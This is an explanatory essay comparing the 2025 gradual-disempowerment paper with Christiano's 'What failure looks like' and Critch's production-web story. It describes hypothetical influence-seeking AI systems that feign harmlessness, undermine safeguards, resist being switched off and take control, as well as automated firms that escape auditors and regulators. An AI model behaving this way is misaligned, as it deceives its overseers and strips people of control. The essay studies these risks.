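# What was new in the 2025 arguments about gradual disempowerment, compared with the slow-failure accounts of 2019–2021

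## The question and how novelty is judged

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose its influence over the future step by step, as AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) as an alternative to the sudden catastrophes that dominated writing on AI risk. Two of the best-known earlier accounts of slow failure were blog posts by AI researchers, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) and Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Did the 2025 arguments add anything to these posts?

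Christiano argued that machine learning makes it far easier to pursue what people can measure than what they want, so a society that relies on it gradually comes to pursue good measurements instead of good outcomes. Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need human workers or customers. Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they could not run without them, and that AI removes this dependence.

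The three accounts are related, which makes them harder to compare. David Krueger, one of the 2025 paper's six authors, wrote a long report with Critch in 2020 on AI and human survival, and the paper cites both Christiano and Critch.

### The terms

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) provides useful vocabulary. It defines AI alignment as the problem of making an AI system behave well by the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. In the simplest case, called single-single alignment, one AI system reliably does what one person or organization wants. Christiano's "intent alignment" is close to this.

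Critch and Krueger expected that once one party could hand important work to a powerful AI system, many parties would soon be delegating to many systems. Other parties would want a share in controlling the first system, and its makers or their rivals would have reason to copy it. Critch and Krueger left open how well people would manage this. Their hopeful example was the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed 14 years after scientists discovered that certain industrial gases damage the ozone layer. They also gave a discouraging example, the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which they traced to competing traders' use of algorithms.

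The slow-failure accounts differ in what they assume about alignment. Christiano presented his story as what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment. Critch thought that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to prevent his, and Kulveit and colleagues take the same view of theirs. They also use "alignment" more broadly, to mean the degree to which any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want. This broader usage is not in itself a discovery, since a political scientist might describe a "misaligned state" as an unresponsive one.

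These authors were writing against the takeover scenario, in which AI systems that seek power seize control from humans, usually suddenly. Official definitions of "loss of control" are fairly close to that scenario. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, describes the risk as humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Gradual disempowerment could fall outside such a definition, because people in general could lose influence each year even if every model obeyed its owner and every off switch worked. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for such cases by arguing that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, since enough disruption would cause that loss.

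Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers usually call it fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years. The speed of the takeoff can differ from the speed of the failure. In the second half of Christiano's post, AI systems gain influence over a long period and then cause a sudden breakdown. Critch told his story at both speeds and asked readers not to dwell on the difference. He cared more that the scenario be multipolar, with several AI-equipped powers active at once, rather than unipolar, with only one. Takeoff speed does affect how plausible a multipolar scenario is. Christiano granted that a fast enough takeoff would leave little time for AI to spread through society, and that his expectations would then move toward the standard takeover picture, with the same basic problems arising inside a single laboratory.

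Nick Bostrom's standard definition of an existential catastrophe, in *Existential Risks* (2002), includes outcomes that don't kill everyone. It covers any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Kulveit and colleagues rely on the second half. They count it as an existential catastrophe if people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and they add that this could plausibly end in extinction too. Critch's production web ends in extinction, once the machines have used up or ruined the farmland, water and air that humans need. Christiano's slow ending leaves human values in the world as one force among many, and not a strong one. The endings differ, but that is weak evidence of different mechanisms, because the same causal process can stop early or continue.

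The last term is proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people care about but cannot easily measure. Christiano's examples include reported crimes as a proxy for crime, and wealth on paper as a proxy for control over resources. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by discouraging people from reporting them.

### Mechanism, evidence or a new name

A 2025 claim contains a new mechanism if it describes a causal step that could operate even if every earlier mechanism were absent. It contains new evidence if it reports an observation that should strengthen or weaken belief in some step. It is relabeling if it only renames earlier steps. An intermediate case, probably the most common, is a claim that applies an old step to a new domain or offers a theory of why the step happens.

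Suppose that trout are vanishing from a river, and in 2019 a biologist blames a tannery upstream for poisoning the water. Six years later four more people publish on the subject. An engineer blames a weir that keeps the trout from reaching the gravel where they spawn. This is a new mechanism, because the weir would block the fish even in clean water. A chemist finds lethal doses of chromium in the dead trout and none in healthy trout from the next valley, which is new evidence for the biologist's claim. An essayist writes a widely shared piece on "riverine attrition", which is a new name for the biologist's explanation. An economist traces the same waste to the oyster beds at the river mouth and works out why the tannery's owners find dumping cheaper than treatment. This extends the biologist's account and gives it a theory, though it does not identify a new poison.

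Some supposed evidence about AI doesn't help us choose between competing accounts, because they all lead us to expect it. For example, a company that replaces staff with software fits all three slow-failure accounts, as well as many optimistic forecasts.

The test is hard to apply because its result depends on how much detail is used to describe each step. Most slow-failure accounts are the same if described loosely ("competition squeezes people out"), but all of them differ when described in enough detail. One practical check is whether the newer mechanism would still operate if the older one were fixed. Perfect measures of human welfare would fix the problem Christiano described, and less competition between companies would go a long way toward fixing the one Critch described. If governments would still neglect people whose work and taxes they no longer needed, even with both of these changes,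 then the 2025 paper has a mechanism of its own.

An argument's novelty can depend heavily on which earlier work it is compared with, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) shows. It argues that humans could keep nominal authority but lose real influence, the same end state that Kulveit and colleagues describe, through the rational strategy of one AI system constrained to serve human welfare. According to the paper, the 2025 mechanism depends on competition among many systems. If that is right and the paper's derivation holds, its own mechanism is new by comparison, because it does not require competition.

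The case for novelty is less clear in comparison with Christiano's post. Christiano had already described influence-seeking systems that score well in training because scoring well is a good way to gain influence, and that may go on to compromise the safeguards against them. *The Veto Variable* says that his account got the direction right. It claims to add a ratio meant to explain why even a correctly specified welfare goal penalizes an AI system so little for capturing its own oversight. That is close to a theory of a step Christiano had already described, but not quite, because his influence-seekers had picked up the wrong goals and this system has a right one.

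Whether a claim is new has no bearing on whether it is true. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, calls them a novel class of account but judges their forecasts "rather unlikely", because they bring social domains into the discussion without working them out. An old idea that is correct would be more useful to anyone deciding what to do about AI than a new one that is wrong.

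An argument can be new since 2021 without having been first made in 2025. If a schoolteacher had written to the local paper about the weir in 2023, the weir would still be new relative to the biologist's account of 2019, but the engineer would not have been the first to point it out. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues write that one category of risk, which Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had described in 2023, "matches ours".

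### Forerunners

Christiano and Critch had predecessors too, including Bostrom, who used the term "whimpers" for futures in which a posthuman civilization evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until almost nothing we value is left. In his sketch, agents who spend some of their resources on unproductive "hobbies" lose out to agents who spend none. If property rights are nearly perfect, the hobbyists keep what they own but their share of the total shrinks. Without such rights, their possessions dwindle until they die out. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs. Bostrom, however, was thinking about a posthuman future and property rights over cosmic distances, not the labor market of the next decade.

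*Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, came nearer to the later stories. It is about companies that algorithms run, staff and own. In its simplest example, a steel company buys only mining robots and a robot company buys only steel, and the two keep supplying each other whether or not any human wants either product. Alexander thought such a closed loop should form only by accident, because humans would start the first companies to sell things to people and would remain the shareholders of last resort. He also expected superintelligence to "explode while still in the lab", before anyone could build an economy around it.

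The third forerunner appeared in February 2019, just before Christiano's account. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that technology can also do harm by changing the situation in which people act, and that in many such situations the danger would be about the same if any one person or company behaved differently. They called this the structural perspective. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced states into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, though historians still dispute how much that mattered. The structural perspective resembles Critch's later idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, which continues regardless of which people, firms or machines carry out its steps. A footnote in *Clarifications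 about structural risk from AI* (2022) describes an idea from the discussion of structural risk as "essentially the same" as Critch's.

Critch credited Alexander, as well as Zwetsloot and Dafoe, in his post. Christiano, who posted soon after Zwetsloot and Dafoe, named no such forerunners, but he said in parentheses that none of his concerns were novel.

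## 2019: Christiano on an economy that optimizes what it can measure

Christiano published *What failure looks like* on the online forum LessWrong in March 2019. He remarked that none of his concerns were novel, and the post does start from an old observation about measurement. Its best-known form is Goodhart's law: when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. Christiano didn't mention the law, and at least one reader thought he should have. His own contribution was a claim about how machine learning would change the problem and a picture of the society that could result. Readers' comments drew out several points the post left unclear.

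### How measurable goals take over

Part I of the post begins with the example of an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or build a model of Bob's behavior and search for the action most likely to win his vote. Neither method requires understanding why it works, because the results come back quickly and are easy to read. But helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice requires understanding the question and reasoning about it, because no quick result will show whether her victory led to the kind of society Bob wants.

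Institutions already favor measurable goals, and Christiano thought machine learning would strengthen this bias by letting people try a huge number of strategies and search through vast numbers of possible actions. He considered human reasoning about what future to build a powerful force at the time, but expected it to grow weaker by comparison.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann asked why advanced AI should be biased toward goals that are easy to measure. He pointed out that humans have this bias too, and that a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue other goals. Christiano agreed that AI need not have the bias. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with current methods, which mostly amount to trying many things and doing more of what works. Part I is therefore a forecast about one family of techniques, and it assumes that nobody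 finds a way to make them pursue what people actually want.

Christiano gives four examples of what happens when people use these techniques to optimize a proxy. Companies serve consumers as measured by profit, and eventually make much of that profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies try to use their gains to affect the world, but end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have had an effect. Police forces reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their own failures and coercing citizens. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems. Eventually the laws seem to work because people can no longer perceive the problems and they hear ever more convincing stories about where the world is going.

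Two of these four cases are about the state, and the last is also about public opinion, so extending the story beyond the economy would not by itself make a later account new.

For a while, people in Christiano's story notice when a proxy has gone wrong and replace it with a better one or ban a particular abuse. As society grows more complex, finding the right fix becomes too hard for human reasoning and requires trial and error. That process also needs a proxy to measure success, perhaps one that covers a longer period. A government that used AI to redesign its crime statistics, for example, would need some measure of whether the new statistics were better. Eventually, the combined efforts of millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against large attempts at reform.

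Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful about this step. He somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default, because they could use capable AI systems to improve their own reasoning. This depends on whether they can recognize good advice before seeing how it turns out. The hope is reasonable because checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it, but it is less reasonable if people have trained the AI advising them to be convincing.

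Christiano expected many people to have a vague sense that something had gone wrong. Populist movements might push hard for reform, though mostly in the wrong direction. States that slowed down substantially would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Competition between states is therefore part of the 2019 account, though Christiano gave it only a sentence. Intellectual elites would be unsure whether things were going badly, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while, and partly because the AI systems' behavior would look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. Most people might never agree that society had gone off course.

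In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Christiano compared humanity's resulting condition to that of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens. The rich person never learns whom to talk to, what is going on, or who is responsible.

### A numerical example

Christiano's post contains no mathematics, but a small model shows what his argument depends on. Suppose a police chief uses software to choose among many policies. Each policy has some real merit, V, which is the crime it prevents, and some manipulation, G, such as discouraging victims from reporting crimes. Across policies, V and G are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero. V has a standard deviation of 1 and G has one of 1.5, so policies differ more in how manipulative they are than in how good they are.

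The software sees only reported crime, so the measured score is V + G. Manipulation leaves victims without help, so the true value is V − G. For a policy with a given score, the expected true value is

score × (1² − 1.5²) / (1² + 1.5²), or about −0.38 × score.

If the software picks the best-scoring of 100 policies, the winning score averages about 4.5 and the expected true value is about −1.7. With 10,000 policies, the score rises to about 6.9 and the expected true value falls to about −2.7. Searching more policies therefore improves the chief's statistics while leaving the city worse off.

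Now suppose that G is harmless noise, such as random errors in counting, so that the true value is just V. The measure is as inaccurate as before, but the expected true value is now about +1.4 for the best of 100 policies and +2.1 for the best of 10,000, so more search still helps. Christiano's story therefore requires manipulation that does fairly large harm, not just a poor measure. With these numbers, more search lowers the expected true value only if each unit of manipulation destroys more than about 0.44 units of value.

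| Type of manipulation | True value, best of 100 | True value, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, standard deviation 1.5 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Harmless noise, standard deviation 1.5 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| Harmful, standard deviation 0.5 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

In the bottom row, manipulation is harmful, but optimizing the measure works well because the software has few effective ways to manipulate anyone. A society could prosper for decades under these conditions, then begin to decline without changing its measures if new technology made manipulation much more effective. In this model, the decline begins when policies start to differ more in how much they manipulate people than in how good they are.

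History so far looks more like the bottom row than the top one. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) reports an observation by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that since the industrial revolution, people seem to have used more and more proxies and optimized them harder and harder, while life has kept getting better. This is good evidence against a general rule that optimizing proxies makes people worse off. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, which Christiano claimed would change the balance. But he offered no data for that claim, and cases from AI products came only later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had the opposite reaction to Garfinkel's, and asked in a comment whether Christiano's post simply described current events.

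Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, discusses a real example, CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and officers' activity. Drawing on a podcast, Clarke writes that New York's reported crime was down 80 percent one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40 percent. If these figures are right, reported crime exaggerated a real improvement, but they don't show whether CompStat made cities safer. Clarke thought it plausible that the pressure to meet targets had left cities less safe than they would have been without the system, because other successful policies introduced at the same time could explain the fall in crime.

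Jan Kulveit, who became the first author of the 2025 paper, offered another reason for hope in a 2019 comment. He suggested that human values might be a complex combination of easily measured goals and models of the world, in which case a good enough set of proxies could represent what people care about. He added that he didn't know whether this was true or would stay true as the systems grew.

### Influence-seeking systems

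In Part I, AI systems pursue the proxies people gave them. In Part II, training produces some systems that seek influence and pursue the proxy only as long as it helps them gain influence. Christiano explained the difference in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019). One problem is that people may have no test for whether an action was right. The other is that, even if they know what is right, they may be unable to tell a system that is doing it from one waiting for a chance to do something else.

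Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But developers change their systems gradually, so they might get one that does roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to gain from pretending.

At first the influence-seekers would make themselves useful and look harmless. A few would fail openly, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. If people handled these small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to prompt a larger response. Eventually society would rely on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large number failed together, which Christiano called a correlated automation failure. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might trigger such a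 failure. The first systems to fail would expose others to conditions unlike those of their training, and those systems would start to fail too. Influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate.

People could also lose control without bloodshed. Military leaders might issue an order, find that it has no effect, and then find that their attempts to respond have no effect either.

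The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted the logic of the breakdown, arguing that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to police one another. When he later reread the post, he found Part II too vague about which shocks would be irrecoverable and lowered his confidence in it. Christiano thought that people would probably solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He told AI Impacts that failure to align AI made the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, but said he had made the number up.

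### Would more capable agents leave people worse off?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), drawing on research into principal-agent problems. These arise when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act for it but can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can then earn more than the job would otherwise pay, an extra that economists call an agency rent, and the principal may get less of what it wants.

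Hanson took Christiano to be predicting that these losses would grow so fast as AI became more capable that people would end up far worse off than before. He knew of no research that supported this. Economists had found that agency problems are harder when agents can hide more of what they do, when outcomes are noisy, and when agents can easily coordinate with one another, but not that smarter agents make them worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch hiring people to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and suspected the opposite.

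Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents. He said it didn't. AI systems would collect ordinary rents, and humans would probably be richer in absolute terms. But humanity would go from being the only great power to having a competitor, and its share of influence over the future would shrink. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Principal-agent models can estimate how much rent an agent will extract, but not how it will use the money, such as whether it will buy weapons.

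This answers Hanson's objection but weakens the original story. Extortion, theft and police coercion sound like absolute harm, and Carlier and Davidson conceded that Hanson had read the post reasonably. The numerical example above also illustrates the stronger claim, that optimization can make people worse off in absolute terms. Christiano's reply defends only the weaker claim that people lose relative influence, with absolute losses coming later if there is a conflict. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said he was baffled to hear that Christiano had not meant an agency problem, and he described the remaining worry as one about redistribution of wealth. Any large social change might redistribute wealth, and he didn't see why AI would do so more, or more suddenly, than other changes.

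The research that Hanson cited is also a limited guide. Despite an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent, which is the situation that matters here. Results in this field depend heavily on each model's assumptions. Most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong had challenged in the case of advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson thought this problem less serious, because people who couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would soon stop using them. They concluded that existing research provides little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. New models might be more informative, since the size of agency rents would help determine how rich AI systems become. Rents should rise if AI systems are harder to monitor, and fall if developers can easily copy them and make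 the copies compete.

Hanson's objection therefore identifies missing evidence in Part I but doesn't refute it. More capable advisers help the child monarch if they mainly come up with better policies, and do harm if they mainly come up with more flattering reports. Christiano gave reasons to fear the flattering reports but didn't show that they would outweigh the better policies.

### What would make the failure permanent

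A police chief who understood the numerical example would ignore the scores, since a policy picked at random has an expected true value of zero. Christiano's story therefore needs a reason why people would keep following bad measures until it is too late to stop. Clarke saw this gap, because Part I does not directly cause human extinction and so is an existential catastrophe in its own right only if the world gets stuck there.

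Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could lock the situation in. Companies and governments that refuse to use AI may lose profits or elections to those that do, even if they all see the long-term danger. People who benefit from the systems will lobby to protect them. Real uncertainty about whether things are going badly will slow any response, especially because the impressive statistics will all support the optimists. Society may also come to depend on AI as heavily as it now depends on electricity, and close the schools that taught people to do the work themselves. Finally, AI systems may resist reforms that would switch them off or change their goals, because those reforms would lower their scores. Clarke used the first three mechanisms to explain delay and the last two to explain why the delay might never end.

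The closest historical parallel in the post is the colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, and the trade did make Māori better off at first. Together, the sales gave British settlers the means to dominate the country. The case shows how a people can lose control of its future through bargains that made sense one at a time. But it fits Part I less well than it first appears, because the British had their own aims from the beginning and later completed their takeover by breaking agreements, confiscating land and waging war.

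Christiano also expected force, or something close to it. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers were concluding that robot armies would never seize control. Christiano agreed that Part I was misleading in one respect. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive shortly before an explosion of technological progress, so the slow decline might look brief to an onlooker. A robot takeover might follow perhaps a year or so after things went wrong. He had focused on the earlier period because it was people's last chance to change the outcome. In a later clarification, he called the catastrophic versions of Part I a form of misaligned power-seeking, and said that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent.

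The 2019 account is therefore closer to a takeover scenario than its reputation suggests. The decline is gradual, but Christiano thinks it becomes irreversible mainly because AI systems seek power. An account in which people permanently lost their influence without power-seeking AI would add something to his.

Dependence on AI is the mechanism on Clarke's list closest to this. Clarke observed that Part I would be the first time in history that the economy could function without most humans, and concluded that people would find it very hard to give up AI. Clarke did not ask whether companies and governments that no longer needed people would keep serving them. In a footnote to the same post, Clarke raised the worry that Part I could happen even if researchers solved intent alignment, but left that possibility "for another time".

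## 2020–2021: Critch's production web and the dispute it started

Critch and Krueger took up part of that question in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published in June 2020. They concluded that companies being able to do without people could lead to human extinction. In March 2021 Critch turned the idea into a story. Christiano and several other researchers then argued with him about whether it could happen to people whose AI systems did what they wanted.

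### From unemployment to extinction

Critch and Krueger list several social conditions that would make an AI catastrophe more likely. One of them, the "economic displacement of humans", begins with ordinary unemployment. AI systems gradually replace human workers until machines do most of the trading and consuming. Critch and Krueger expected many people to find this future bleak but did not yet consider it a threat to human survival.

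The production web becomes a threat once autonomous corporations can manage without human suppliers or customers. Idealistic founders might set up the first ones to make finance or manufacturing more transparent and efficient. Others might follow in mining, oil drilling and forestry, giving the group its own raw materials. If these corporations could then sustain and expand an economy entirely without people, humanity would lose what Critch and Krueger call its trade leverage, the ability to influence the corporations by refusing to deal with them.

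Critch and Krueger needed two more ideas to get from lost leverage to extinction. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change even by unanimous agreement. Such a technology need not be more intelligent than people in general, just as a virus can kill an animal without being smarter than it. They also argued that humans are fragile because they need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore kill people sooner or later unless someone took care to prevent it.

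A self-sufficient machine economy could be prepotent, and perhaps nobody would have made it safe, since no particular person or group would have built it. Critch and Krueger allowed that, as an exception, the leading corporations might agree to provide people with something like social assistance and environmental protection, even though people no longer produced anything the corporations needed. Critch and Krueger's own remedy was to find ways to keep humans, and AI systems aligned with humans, economically relevant.

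The fragility argument is the weaker part of this. Critch and Krueger compare a carelessly built prepotent system to a planet generated at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But a machine economy that grew out of a human one would start on a habitable planet that already had farms, waterworks and pollution laws. It would have to outgrow or dismantle them, so extinction looks slower and less certain than the comparison suggests. Critch and Krueger give no estimate of the risk and write that they are not trying to show that an AI catastrophe is likely.

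They also considered only extinction, leaving out futures in which people survive without flourishing, partly to avoid a debate about which futures those are. Krueger's 2025 paper with Kulveit and colleagues covers more than extinction, but the loss of economic leverage it describes was already in the 2020 report.

### The production web

Critch had been urging AI researchers to study how many people and many AI systems interact, but he had not described how a failure in those interactions could kill everyone. He wrote *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* partly to fill that gap.

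The story starts with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants. These analyze a company's cash flow, communications and working relationships, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also supervise their staff directly and resolve some conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

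Companies that hold out begin to fall behind, so all companies come under pressure to automate. The most automated ones can make more deals faster, and a small economy forms among those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. New manufacturers join them, with robots that can build almost anything given the right materials, a site, electricity and a few initial 3D printers. Together these companies form the production web, which can run with no input from companies outside it. One company in the web develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers retire with very generous packages.

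Oversight fails next. The web's companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Regulators struggle to understand how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Courts are little help, because antitrust policy is mainly meant to prevent harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

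Eventually people become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the web's facilities are too widespread, well defended and tied to basic needs for people to stop them. The companies no longer need to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. They gradually deplete or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people, unlike machines, need to survive.

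The story therefore already contains the idea that companies treat people well only while they depend on them. Critch gives this step only a sentence, and the dependence is slightly different from the one in ARCHES (2020). In ARCHES, people lose their leverage because they have nothing left to trade. In the production web, the companies are still handing out cheap goods some time after most of the workers are gone, so they mainly need people not to interfere. People can restrain a company by refusing to work for it or buy from it, and also by threatening to shut it down. A full account of disempowerment has to explain how they lose both powers.

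### The same process with different actors

Critch told the story three times with different details. He wanted to show that the outcome does not depend on who takes which step.

| Version | Jobs automated first | How the web handles money | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Switches to digital currencies | Lose track of the companies |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a | As in 1a |
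| 1c | Management | Uses banks that have automated themselves | Demand detailed reports, then loosen their rules or fall behind |

Version 1c is the most informative about the state. Some countries relax their regulations to attract production-web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose significance. When worried citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Critch treated the state as a regulator that loses control of the companies, and did not ask whether a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would start to neglect them.

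Critch called the pattern common to all three versions a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant. Similarly, Critch thought that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might achieve nothing, and might even be harder than changing the rules under which all of them operate.

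A robust process usually has a control loop, which corrects departures from some course, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window. In the production web, the control loop is competitive pressure. If a chief executive refuses to automate, customers go to a faster rival, and if a country insists on strict rules, companies expand somewhere else. Nobody has to intend the overall result, and Critch advised against thinking of the process itself as an agent. He thought Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective lacked this attention to control loops, which is his clearest addition to it.

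It is unclear how strong the loop would be. One reader, who recommended the post to everyone they mentored, thought it assumed too much efficiency, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers sometimes revolt against changes. Critch also noted that competition has sometimes raised standards and that it works differently in different industries. He offered the story as an illustration and cited no data on how fast competition would push any real industry toward full automation.

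His post also includes fast versions. In one, a war begins when an automated system for detecting attacks malfunctions. In another, an economy of automated organizations starts covering the Earth with factories in its second year.

### What competition leaves unexplained

Competition explains why companies automate, why they stop waiting for human banks, and why no country wants to be the first to slow the companies down, but not why they would harm their own shareholders. The story explains that harm with a claim about the companies' objectives. Critch writes that one could loosely describe each company as maximizing production, but that its true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which were trained to produce good business practices in the early days of the management software.

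This is close to Christiano's 2019 account, in which AI systems trained on measurable success keep pursuing it even when it no longer matches what people want. If the software instead faithfully pursued what each company's owners wanted, competition would still push companies to automate, but the profits would go to the owners. The owners would spend some of that money on food and clean water, which other companies would compete to supply. If the objectives were flawed but competition was weak, an uneasy board could switch the software off for a month to investigate without losing the business.

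The production web seems to need both failures. Its opaque objectives were not new. Competitive pressure was also familiar, since Christiano had described how states that slow down fall behind, but Critch gave it a much larger role.

### Where would an aligned company turn against its owners?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Critch's post that the failures he described were ordinary alignment failures, because the management assistants were not pursuing their users' goals. She agreed that a world with many AI systems raises some additional problems. For example, systems aligned with different users might ruin something they all share, and aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. But she thought people with aligned AI could ask it to design more cooperative successors, so solving single-single alignment might also solve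 much of the cooperation problem.

Christiano made a similar objection by asking about particular decisions. Why would a company aligned with its shareholders aim to maximize production? It might do so to make money, but that doesn't determine what it does with the money. Where would it use its resources against its shareholders' interests? Why wouldn't an aligned chief executive explain to the board what was coming? If oxygen was running out, why wouldn't machines that worked for people put as much effort into securing it as into building factories? He pointed out that humans already trade under competitive pressure, and that most of what they make ends up as things people want.

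Another commenter thought this assumed too much about present-day companies. Companies try to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders, who may also breathe the pollution from a company's factories.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The automated executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder. Each step reduces alignment only slightly, but the reductions add up. Critch noted that 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, while 0.9999 raised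 to the same power is nowhere near 1 (it is about 10⁻⁴⁴).

Christiano did not accept that such a system was aligned. In his view, a system that kept its owner happy with each decision while drifting further from what the owner really wanted was a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

This disagreement was partly about the word "aligned", but another commenter pointed out that it also depended on a factual question, namely how much work it would take to check and correct the system. If a single team could do it in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and the competition that made the company skip the check caused most of the harm. If a check took a large part of the effort spent training the system, misalignment would look like the main problem. Nobody in 2021 could say which was more realistic for an AI system able to run a company.

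### The cost of caring about people

Critch's argument also depended on competition putting companies that looked after people at a disadvantage. Christiano thought the disadvantage would be tiny. He gave the example of someone who saves 95 percent of their income when the average is 99 percent. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

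The loss is even smaller in a simple model in which wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved. While the whole economy grows 10,000-fold, the person's wealth grows by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900,

so they keep about 69 percent of their original share. The result depends heavily on how much people need or want to spend. By the same formula, someone who saves 80 percent keeps about 17 percent of their original share, and someone who saves half keeps about 1 percent, although even that person becomes roughly 100 times richer. Christiano expected the cost of keeping humans safe and comfortable to be low compared with everything such an economy would produce. He also noted that taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

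Critch agreed that supporting humans would require few resources in the long run. He worried about an earlier period, in which organizations that aim only to gain power might quickly outcompete the rest. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture develops that cares only about efficiency. It makes its host culture more productive, but so subtly that neither side's leaders call for a treaty. The other culture responds by letting a similar subculture develop. Because the two subcultures want the same simple thing, they may cooperate better than their hosts do and eventually overwhelm them.

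Christiano could not see why the power-maximizing companies would cooperate. He argued that an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese widget makers would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition should select against sharing. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. They could, but companies that cared about people could make the same agreement, so the example doesn't explain why the power-maximizers would outcompete them.

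Shulman expected governments to intervene. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion, so a handful of governments could force a slowdown. They had regulated companies and invaded small countries over matters much less serious than human extinction. AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about the danger would tell leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including them.

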